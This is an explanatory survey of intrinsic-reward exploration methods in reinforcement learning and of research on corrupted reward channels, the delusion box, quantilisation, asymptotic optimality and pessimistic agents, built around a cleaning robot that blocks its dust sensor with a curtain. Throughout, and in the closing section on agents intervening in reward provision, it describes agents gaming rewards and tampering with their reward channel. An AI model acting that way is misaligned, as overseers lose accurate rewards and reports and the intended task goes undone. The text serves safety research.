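
### Uncertainty that data can remove

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment or the sensors. The agent can reduce only the first by gathering more data. The robot's error about the lamp is epistemic, and its lasting error about the display is aleatoric.

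The aleatoric part of the error remains however much the model learns. Suppose a different display shows 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict 0.9, so it is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 the rest of the time, an average absolute error of 0.18. Further learning can remove only the error above 0.18.

In practice, the floor also depends on the model. A display driven by a pseudo-random number generator is deterministic, but a small network may never learn to predict it. Bhaskara and Wang include this error in the floor too, since an agent with limited capacity is better off spending its time on what its model can learn.

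An agent rewarded for raw prediction error can get stuck at a source of randomness, because it keeps earning reward for errors that learning can't reduce. The standard example is a television showing static, which gives the problem its name. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes the case where the television is already on from the case where the agent turns it on with a remote control.

### Pathak's curiosity module

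In 2017 Pathak and colleagues proposed measuring prediction error only on features that relate to the agent's own actions. Their curiosity module has three parts:

1. An encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers, the features.
2. An inverse model takes the features from before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes also train the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action. Its squared error is the intrinsic reward.

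Leaves moving outside the kitchen window don't help the inverse model predict whether the robot turned left or right. The encoder therefore tends to leave them out, and the robot gets no curiosity reward for failing to predict them. The features are more likely to include the curtain because the robot can move it. The module should steer the robot towards things it can affect, which may include its own sensors.

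The remote control exposes a weakness in this design. If pressing a button changes the picture at random, the change is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the inverse model can use it and the encoder may keep it. In a second study from 2018, Burda, Pathak and other colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. They tested prediction error on Pathak's features and on the features of a random network. The television drastically slowed the agent's progress towards the reward in both cases, though some agents learned to collect it consistently after enough training.

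### Disagreement, noise estimates and memory

In 2019 Pathak and colleagues replaced prediction error with disagreement. The agent trains several world models with different starting weights, and its reward is the variance of their predictions. Before the robot has touched the switch, three models might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the lamp, which gives a variance of about 0.08. Once they have all been trained on enough coin flips, they predict about 0.5 for the display, so the variance is close to zero even though every prediction is still wrong. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train and run several models.

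Another approach uses one model and estimates the noise. In the method that Mavor-Parker and colleagues published in 2022, called AMA, the network predicts both the next state and how much it is likely to vary. The reward is

squared error − λ × predicted variance

where the designer chooses λ. With λ = 1 and a prediction of 0.5, the squared error on the coin-flip display is 0.25 and the correct variance is also 0.25, so the reward is zero. But the agent first has to learn the variance. While its estimate is only 0.05, it still earns 0.2 per look.

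Bhaskara and Wang's Curiosity-Critic estimates the floor directly. It starts from the world model's total improvement across all the transitions the agent has visited. Measuring this after each step would require testing the model on the agent's whole history, but most of the terms cancel in the undiscounted sum over a training run. Each visit contributes only the error at the time of the visit minus the error on the same transition at the end of training. The final error isn't available yet, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the errors that remain after each training step. Schmidhuber's two rewards fit the same formula. The first sets the final error to zero, and the second replaces it with the error one step later.

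The critic's task is easier than the world model's, because it only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict, not what comes next. On a small grid world that mixed learnable and random transitions, Curiosity-Critic produced a more accurate world model, in less time, than raw prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. Bhaskara and Wang chose a minimal environment to isolate the effect of the reward, so the result is weak evidence about agents that learn from camera images.

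The third remedy replaces prediction error with a measure of how hard an observation is to reach. In 2018 Savinov and colleagues gave the agent a memory of its observations from the current episode, and trained a network to predict whether the agent could get from one observation to another in a few steps. The agent earns a bonus only when its current observation is more than a few steps from everything in memory. Any channel on the television is one button press from any other, so a new channel should earn nothing, provided the network can recognise this even for pictures it has never seen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* argues that bonuses based on similarity to past states need a varied memory before they can reliably ignore noise, and waste many samples on noise early in training.

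### Learning Progress Monitoring

The method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), returns to Schmidhuber's second idea but tests the improvement on new data. The agent updates its world model at regular intervals. A separate error model learns to predict how large the errors of the previous version were for each observation and action. When the agent makes a new observation, its reward is

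expected log error of the previous version − actual log error of the current version

where the error is the mean squared error. For the coin-flip display, both versions have a squared error of 0.25, so the reward is zero. If the lamp's expected error was 0.25 and its new error is 0.0625, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio of the two errors, and a fall from 0.0004 to 0.0001 earns just as much.

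The paper also compares the reward with information gain, a measure of how much the data have changed the agent's beliefs about its model. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and each is zero only when the other is. The paper describes this as a monotone relationship, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the reward increases with information gain.

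The first test used handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With LPM, the rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's took about 400 steps, and for a time it gave a higher reward for the random transition. EDT, a relative of the reachability memory that measures distance in time, kept giving that transition the higher reward throughout.

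The second test was a three-room maze with 2,176 states. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most states in both noisy versions, 1,434 and 1,340. In the version without noise, EDT visited 1,276 states and LPM about 1,269, a figure inferred from LPM's overall average. On average over the three versions, LPM led the next best method by 7.6%.

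The clearest comparison comes from MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| Reward | Bins visited without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
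|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Temporal distance to memory (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Learned distance between states (EME) | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise estimate (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Pathak's curiosity module | 90.9 | 12.8 |

With noise added, Pathak's module fell from second place to last, as expected when the agent controls the noise. LPM lost the least, but it came fifth without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's coverage had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

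In the Atari tests, two extra idle actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons and lost less than 5% of its score to noise in each of three games. EME had the highest score on the ordinary version of Space Invaders but scored nothing on the noisy one. These tests are good evidence that learning progress resists noise, but they don't show that it explores better when there is little noise.

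Some researchers now include learning progress in the definition of curiosity. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which concerns agents built on language models, lists four defining features: a model that predicts the environment, updates to it during interaction, a reward for the model's improvement, and actions chosen based on that reward. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error lacks the third feature.

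### Time spent in a noisy room

Random network distillation doesn't predict the next state. If a television cycles through a few channels, they soon become familiar and the bonus disappears, but if every picture is new, the agent can keep earning a bonus for a long time.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, tested this in a maze with four rooms. The agent started in the top-left room and had to reach a goal in the bottom-right one. Its observation included an extra number, which changed at random at every step in the bottom-left room and was always zero in the other rooms.

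They compared PPO with random network distillation against a goal-conditioned agent, which receives a description of its goal and learns to move towards states that resemble the goal. As the goal-conditioned agent explores without success, the states it has visited come to look less like the goal, so it moves on. The agent with random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, and continued to do so after finding the goal.

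The noise did not trap the agent, though. Without noise, the agent with random network distillation reached the goal in 90% of attempts and the goal-conditioned agent in 98%. With noise, these rates fell by about 11% and 8%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the two agents used different learning algorithms.

Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the maze into small cells, including cells for different values of the random number. The agent with random network distillation visited 91% of them and the goal-conditioned agent 36%. In another version, where the agents could move freely in a third dimension irrelevant to the goal, the figures were 65% and 40%. Bastankhah and colleagues regard the extra coverage as waste, which it is if the agent only has to reach the goal. But an agent that explores irrelevant parts of its environment is also more likely to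 find a way to interfere with its reward channel, if one exists.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that rewards itself using learned representations of how states follow one another in time. The agent visited every state of a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region, so an agent can resist noise and still explore broadly, at least in a simple grid.

### The alarm environment

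All these experiments measure the combined effect of the reward and the learning algorithm. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, study the reward alone by calculating which policies would maximise it. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never.

At startup the agent makes an irreversible choice between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, the machine shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. If it plays, the machine never shows it that answer, but the display stays on. At each display reading, the agent chooses a button that sets a digit, and a fair coin flip sets the digit's colour. Display readings alternate with alarm readings, which show whether the alarm is ringing and are the same in both modes. The agent knows from the start how the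 display works, so it learns nothing by watching it.

Inspection gives the agent all the information that playing would. After inspecting, the agent can reproduce what it would have seen by playing if it simulates the display with its own coin flips and copies down the real alarm readings. Playing can't reproduce the answer from inspection, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

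For rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs, Viteri and colleagues assume a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm reading, 1/8 at the second, and so on. One of the rewards they examine is surprise, defined as −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. Its expected size, in bits, is:

| Reading | After inspecting | After playing |
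|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 |
| First display reading | 0 | 1 |
| First alarm reading | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Second display reading | 0 | 1 |
| Second alarm reading | 0.25 | 0.49 |

The agent that plays earns one bit from every coin flip, forever. It also earns more from the alarm, which surprises it more because it skipped the answer. With γ = 0.9, playing is worth about 8.0 bits in total and inspecting about 2.7. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy plays, whatever the discount factor, and that the same holds for a reward equivalent to squared prediction error. Here the agent already makes the best possible forecasts, so a better world model wouldn't help.

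Count-based rewards lead to the same choice for a different reason. The machine has four possible readings, 0 to 3, and the agent earns 1/√(N + 1) for a reading it has seen N times. After inspection almost every reading is 0, and the agent earns less than 21 over 100 steps. If it plays and always presses the button for the higher digit, most of its readings fall among three values, and it earns about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that playing is the only optimal choice over any fixed period of at least 64 steps. Over an unlimited period both totals are infinite, so the reward no longer distinguishes between the two choices.

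### Rewards for changes in belief

An agent can avoid the display if its reward depends on how much its beliefs about the world change. One such reward is information gain, which here is the expected reduction in uncertainty about when, if ever, the alarm will ring. A coin flip on the display doesn't reduce this uncertainty, so it earns nothing. Inspection earns one bit immediately. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, inspecting is worth about 1.68 bits and playing about 1.27, so the agent inspects. Viteri and colleagues show that three other measures of belief change also favour inspection for every γ below 1.

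Without discounting, information gain no longer favours either choice. The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty, and on average the alarm readings remove all of it in the long run, even if the agent never inspects. The two choices also tie under the Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the agent's probabilities.

The tie also shows that playing is less harmful than it might seem. After ten silent alarm readings, an agent that chose to play would put the probability of a later ring at about one in a thousand, so its average uncertainty soon becomes very small. Viteri and colleagues still count the choice as a permanent loss because they require the agent's evidence to be good enough in every possible world, including worlds where the alarm rings after a million steps.

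The way a reward measures belief change can also affect what the agent chooses to learn. In another example, the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. With γ = 0.9, information gain gives a total reward of 4 for the first option and 2.71 for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first option gives 1.875 and the second still gives 2.71. The agent then chooses to learn less, because the total reward is higher when its beliefs change in stages.

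Viteri and colleagues prove a limited result about compression progress, a related reward for finding shorter descriptions of past data, though they don't test LPM on the alarm. They imagine a machine with two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the machine as a 0 or a 1, and the other gives the result of a coin flip. After the first press, the machine repeats the same reading forever. A learner that doesn't know which button is which can't tell the two kinds of history apart. For any such learner, some wiring of the buttons makes pressing the uninformative one an optimal policy.

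### Optimal policies and training runs

These proofs describe an agent that has already found the policy that maximises its reward. Viteri and colleagues state that the agent may gather more evidence while learning than that policy does. For example, suppose an agent learns the alarm task by epsilon-greedy exploration over 10,000 separate attempts, with ε at 0.1. The machine has three actions, one for inspecting and two for playing, so the agent will inspect about 333 times even if playing always looks best. Its training data will contain hundreds of answers, though its final policy may never inspect.

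Conversely, an optimal policy may require a long sequence of actions that the agent never discovers during training, as with the combination lock.

Whether an agent discovers reward-channel interference depends more on what happens during training than on the optimal policy. If the cleaning robot is rewarded for prediction error as well as dust, it may spend most of its time in front of a television. On the way there, it could brush against the curtain and get a reading of 50 grams. If the television's static earns it less reward than 50 grams per step, the robot can learn to leave the television and return to the curtain.

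## Corrupt rewards and agents that must try everything, 2011–2021

The robot returns to the curtain because it maximises the reward it observes, and a blocked sensor gives a higher reading than anything else in the flat. An agent with a different objective might discover the same trick and not use it again. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau compared how four kinds of agent would behave if given a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its own observations.

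### The delusion box

With the box, every action has two parts, an ordinary action such as moving or sweeping and a short program for the box. The program converts the true observation into the one the agent receives. At first the program passes everything on unchanged. The curtain is a crude version of the box, since it can replace the dust reading but not the camera image.

The four agents plan in the same way and differ in what they maximise:

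- The reinforcement learning agent maximises observed reward. It can program the box to output the highest reward, 1, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to observe as soon as possible that it has reached a goal. The box can output observations that meet this test.
- The prediction-seeking agent maximises the number of observations it predicts correctly. The box can output the same observation for ever.
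- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

Ring and Orseau argue that the first three will use the box once they are confident enough that it exists. Suppose the reinforcement learning agent gives the box a probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), since an agent without a box could earn at most 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

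P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is about 67% when r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% when r̄ is 0.9, so an agent that already earns a lot needs more evidence before it switches. The goal-seeking agent may need much less. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the value of success. If the goal takes ten real steps but three false observations would satisfy the test, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128.

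The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. It wrote the box's program, so it learns almost nothing from the output, and it can't learn about the rest of the environment while the box is replacing its observations. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent will not use the box consistently. It may still try the box once or twice to find out what it does, and so discover interference, but it has no reason to continue.

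Ring and Orseau's arguments are informal, and they call most of their claims "statements" rather than theorems. They also assume a deterministic environment. In a random one, their measure of knowledge would reward the agent for watching coin flips, because each flip makes the agent's history less probable. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a later knowledge-seeking agent, by Orseau and colleagues, that avoids this problem by maximising expected information gain.

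*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends another remedy, which Hibbard had proposed. The agent computes its utility from its model of the environment instead of from its raw observations, so a false observation adds no utility if the model correctly identifies it as false. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent without one will have simpler accidents first, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

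Ring and Orseau assume that each agent has already explored enough to give the box a high probability, so their results concern only what an agent does after it has found a way to interfere.

### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem into the language of MDPs. An ordinary MDP has one reward function. Their corrupt-reward MDP has a true reward for each state, which measures what the designers intended, and a corruption function C that turns it into the reward the agent receives:

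observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in s)

In most states, C leaves the reward unchanged. When the robot is parked against the curtain, C changes a true reward of 0 grams to an observed reward of 50 grams. Regret depends only on the true reward, which the agent never sees.

Everitt and colleagues' model covers both reward gaming and interference. Their example of gaming is a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. An example of interference is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the model, both are states where the corruption function C inflates the reward.

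Everitt and colleagues first prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image that produces exactly the same observations. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the robot observes 0.6 per step in the kitchen and 1 at the curtain. Two flats fit these readings:

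- In the first flat, the kitchen's true reward is 0.6 and the curtain's is 0.
- In the second flat, the kitchen's true reward is 0.4 and the curtain's is 1.

Over 100 steps, a robot that stays in the kitchen has a regret of 0 in the first flat and 60 in the second, and a robot that stays at the curtain has the reverse. Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two flats add up to 100, while the best possible totals are 60 in the first and 100 in the second. Its two regrets therefore add up to 60, so at least one is 30 or more.

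The theorem allows observed and true reward to be completely unrelated, so the result isn't surprising. Everitt and colleagues next make the problem much easier. They limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent reach any state and stay there, and assume that high true rewards are common, so that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least 0.5. Even so, there are environments in which an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret per step of

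1 − 1/N

where N is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states the regret is 0.99, out of a possible 1. The agent explores, finds the state with the highest observed reward and stays there, and in the worst case that state is corrupt.

An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It might know that two readings in the flat are wrong but have no way to learn which two. Wherever it settles, its data are consistent with a flat in which the reading at that spot is wrong.

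The difficulty is that an ordinary agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so no other reading ever contradicts an inflated one. If the robot could also ask someone in the kitchen how much dust there is by the curtain, it could compare the answers. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if it can learn about each state from a state that is known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt, since the majority is then always right. In their proof, the agent walks at random until it has collected all the readings, then runs UCRL2 on the true rewards, so the curtain doesn't mislead it for long.

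### Acting at random gives no protection

An epsilon-greedy agent's random moves don't always limit the damage from a corrupt state, as Everitt and colleagues show with a two-state example. The agent has ten actions. One leads to an uncorrupted state, where the true and observed rewards are both 0.9. The other nine lead to a corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

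Once the agent has learned these values, it takes the honest action only when a random draw picks it. With ε at 0.1 the probability is 0.01, so the agent spends 99% of its time in the corrupt state and earns an average true reward of 0.009. Raising ε hardly helps, since even an agent that always acts at random is in the honest state only 10% of the time. A soft-max agent, which is more likely to take actions with higher estimated values, can't do better than 10% either, because the honest action has the lowest estimate.

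The example favours the corrupt state. If only one of the ten actions led there, an epsilon-greedy agent would take longer to find it, but would still spend 91% of its time there after learning the state's higher value.

### Quantilisation

Everitt and colleagues instead propose a quantilising agent, which builds on an idea from Taylor. In its simple form, the agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a random state from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

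To see why this helps, suppose there are 1,000 states, one of them is corrupt, and the conditions above hold. The best threshold is

δ = 1 − √(1/1000) ≈ 0.968

At least about 32 states meet the threshold. The agent picks the corrupt state with probability at most about 1/32, and otherwise earns a true reward of at least 0.968 per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94, and its regret is at most about 0.06. A reward-maximising agent can have regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

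A quantilising agent visits every state, so it is certain to find the curtain. Its only protection is how it chooses afterwards. In the two-state example, it would pick each state half the time, for an average true reward of 0.45.

The protection also depends on many good states having nearly as much reward as the corrupt ones. The cleaning robot has no such states. If 50 grams counts as a reward of 1, sweeping the kitchen counts as 0.06, so a threshold of 0.968 leaves only the curtain to choose from. Everitt and colleagues expect quantilisation to work well for the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning. For an agent that takes over its reward channel, they think the designers might have to accept a much lower observed reward. They still have some hope for this case because interference may require "very deliberate sequences of actions", which would make interfering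 policies comparatively rare. If that is right, an epsilon-greedy agent would also be slow to find those sequences.

They tested these agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

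| Agent | Observed, one goal | True, one goal | True, two goals | True, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Soft-max Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, however many goals there were. The quantilising agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because it commits to one tile. With one goal and δ at 0.8, its true reward was 0.05, far below the 0.45 that an even choice between the two best tiles would give. A million steps is ample time to find every tile on a grid this small, and none of the agents used optimism or an exploration bonus. The experiment therefore compares what agents do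 after they find the corrupt reward, not how soon they find it.

Everitt and colleagues also define a version for environments where the agent can't collect reward by standing still. This version has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they describe it as impractical.

### Asymptotic optimality

The quantilising agent visits every state because its designers programmed it to. Some theorists want a guarantee that is harder to meet and requires an agent to explore even more thoroughly.

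Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that might face any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. The next observation can depend on the whole history, the agent may never see the same situation twice, and there may be traps. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, with probability 1,

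(best value attainable from where the agent now stands) − (value of the agent's policy) → 0

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the optimal value and the value of its own policy, both measured from its current history, approaches zero when averaged over time. Values are scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1. As with sample complexity, a robot at the bottom of the stairs can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by sweeping the landing well.

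The 2019 paper notes that epsilon-greedy exploration, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling can all achieve asymptotic optimality in MDPs. In general environments, however, epsilon-greedy exploration can fail. Suppose ε is 1/t at step t, and a useful action works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. The agent will make only one random move on average across all these steps, and may well never try the useful action at any of them.

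The agent that Cohen and colleagues presented in 2019, called Inq, was the first shown to be strongly asymptotically optimal in this setting, provided that it doesn't become ever more farsighted. It explores by directed "expeditions" of every length, which it plans so as to learn as much as possible about which environment it is in. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit of

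1/(m²(m + 1))

There is only a finite amount for the agent to learn, so its exploration gradually fades.

An agent with this guarantee can still be extremely slow. At every step, Inq decides at random whether to continue an expedition. For a four-step expedition, the probability of continuing is at most 1/80 at each step, so the chance of completing it on a given attempt is at most about one in 41 million if no other expedition requires the same moves. The epsilon-greedy robot's chance of making the four moves to draw the curtain was about one in six million, so directed exploration isn't automatically faster. In practice the expeditions may overlap a good deal, which would raise Inq's chance.

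### The "Try Everything" lemma

Cohen and colleagues prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. More exactly, with probability 1, the agent will carry out every m-step plan that a program can compute infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof requires one assumption, called No Heaven, that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches 1.

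Suppose, for a contradiction, that the hall has an unmarked button, and that the robot presses it seven times and never again, although it keeps returning to the hall. Now imagine another flat that is identical to the real one until someone presses the button an eighth time, and then gives the highest possible reward forever.

1. The robot never makes the eighth press, so it would observe the same things in both flats and act in the same way.
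2. In the imaginary flat, pressing the button is worth 1 every time the robot is in the hall.
3. The value of the robot's own policy stays below 1 by some fixed margin, because of the No Heaven assumption.
4. In the imaginary flat, the gap between the best value and the robot's value therefore never shrinks to zero.

But a program can compute the imaginary flat, so the robot's guarantee has to hold there too, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of presses. For longer plans, Cohen and colleagues use induction. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, they place the imaginary reward after the last step and repeat the argument.

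The robot's data don't particularly support the imaginary flat, which matters only because the guarantee covers every computable environment, however unlikely. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this drawback with one author's childhood memory of wondering whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

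The lemma implies a theorem that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if some plan would cause it with at least a fixed probability and the agent keeps having recognisable chances to carry out that plan. Otherwise it becomes inaccessible. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that it hasn't happened after 1,000 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, and the lemma provides unlimited attempts.

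Cohen and colleagues have in mind the event of the agent destroying itself. The agent either eventually does so or loses the ability to, and they regard losing that ability as a form of incapacitation for an advanced agent in the real world. They prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, about events that stay accessible at a regular rate.

### Applying the theorem to the reward channel

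Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to reward-channel interference as it does to any other event, though they don't single it out. If the robot is strongly asymptotically optimal, it will eventually block its light sensor unless it loses the chance, for example because somebody takes the curtain down or the robot gets stuck on the landing.

However, interference might break the No Heaven assumption. If the blocked sensor gives the highest reward it can register, and the robot can keep it blocked for ever, then the flat contains a course of action worth nearly 1 and the theorem as stated no longer applies.

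This makes little difference to the first act of interference, because the definition of asymptotic optimality is enough on its own to produce it. Suppose again that 50 grams counts as 1. Sweeping the kitchen for ever is worth 0.06. With γ at 0.9 and four idle moves to the curtain, going there and blocking the beam for ever is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. As long as the robot can reach the curtain but keeps sweeping, the gap between the two values stays at about 0.6, and strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to approach zero. The robot must therefore end up at the curtain, drawn by the reward that breaks the assumption.

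After that, an agent with near-maximal reward could in principle stop exploring without losing its guarantee, and it might never discover a second way to interfere. Cohen and colleagues point out that existing asymptotically optimal agents wouldn't stop exploring. Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and one based on Thompson sampling, satisfy the lemma whether or not a heaven is reachable.

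The result doesn't bound how long the agent will take, and it doesn't favour directed exploration in every environment. In a finite MDP without traps, an epsilon-greedy agent whose ε shrinks as c/n will also eventually block the sensor. The difference is larger in general environments, where the methods known to be asymptotically optimal are directed and epsilon-greedy agents may miss rare opportunities forever. Real training runs are finite, and Turner objects to using convergence arguments to predict what trained agents will do.

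### Agents that stop exploring

An agent can avoid the conclusion by giving up asymptotic optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a probability for each possible environment and maximises its expected reward over all of them. It explores only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by exploring.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns 1 from some unknown step onwards and 0 before that, or it earns 0 for ever, which has a prior probability of one half. With γ at 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent explores early on. But suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing. The probability that this action never pays is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

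(102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again, even if the second action would have paid from step 1,000.

A Bayes-optimal robot might leave the curtain untouched for the same reason, if its prior made a high reading there unlikely enough. This doesn't make the agent safe in general. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent plans in the same Bayesian way, and it uses the delusion box once it assigns the box a high enough probability. The outcome depends on the prior and on what the agent observes.

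### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own proposed agent, Mentee, lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. The mentor could be a person or an existing program that the designers trust. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

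Mentee can gain only a finite amount of information in this way, so the probability of deferring approaches zero. Given a suitable discount factor, Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality, because Mentee may never discover much better policies if its mentor is poor.

They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor had information that the agents lacked, so the test mainly shows that the method works as intended.

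If the mentor never goes near the curtain, Mentee will not explore there either. But Mentee may still generalise, wrongly or correctly, from what it has seen. Cohen and colleagues warn that it could reach a dangerous state while exploiting. Likewise, if its model of the flat predicted that fabric across the beam produces a high reading, it would block the beam without needing to explore.

### Pessimism

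Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, restrain exploitation as well. They modified an optimistic agent by Sunehag and Hutter, which plans for the best case among a set of possible environments, to plan for the worst case instead. Their agent tends to avoid untried actions because they might turn out badly.

The agent adds models of the world to a set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It also defers to a mentor, with a probability that depends on how much better the mentor might do. As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and deferring becomes rare.

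Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if the designers can't describe it. The proof closely mirrors the "Try Everything" argument. In the curtain example, it uses an imaginary flat that is identical to the real one until the robot blocks the beam, after which every reward is zero for ever. While nobody has blocked the beam, this model fits the data as well as the true one, so the robot can't rule it out. As long as the robot keeps it among the models it considers, blocking the beam has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot does something else or hands over to the mentor.

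The probability that this protection holds for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the ratio of the imaginary model's prior probability to w. With w at 0.1 and c at 0.01, a guarantee of 99% requires β to be 0.99999. With β at 0.95 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A period of mentor-led actions before the agent takes over can help by raising the probability of the true model.

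The theorem protects against useful novelties as well as harmful ones. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably never go onto the balcony before its mentor did, even if the balcony were full of dust. The protection also ends once the mentor has blocked the beam. The agent can still improve on its mentor, though. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two familiar actions and one of them earns more, the agent learns to favour that one, whatever the value of β.

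Cohen and Hutter's agent is an idealisation that a computer could run only with very simple classes of models, and they present it as a guide for approximations. They also cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

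## Whether trained agents explore their way to reward interference, 2022–2026

Nobody trains real systems to try everything, or to be as pessimistic as Cohen and Hutter's agent. Turner argued in a 2022 essay that real agents explore far less than convergence theorems assume, and so need not come to seek reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), arguing that an advanced agent has good reason to test whether it can interfere with its reward, so it wouldn't have to find out by accident.

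### Turner's case against the convergence theorems

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The cleaning robot would be one if it reliably chose to block its sensor and leave the flat dirty rather than clean the flat with the sensor switched off.

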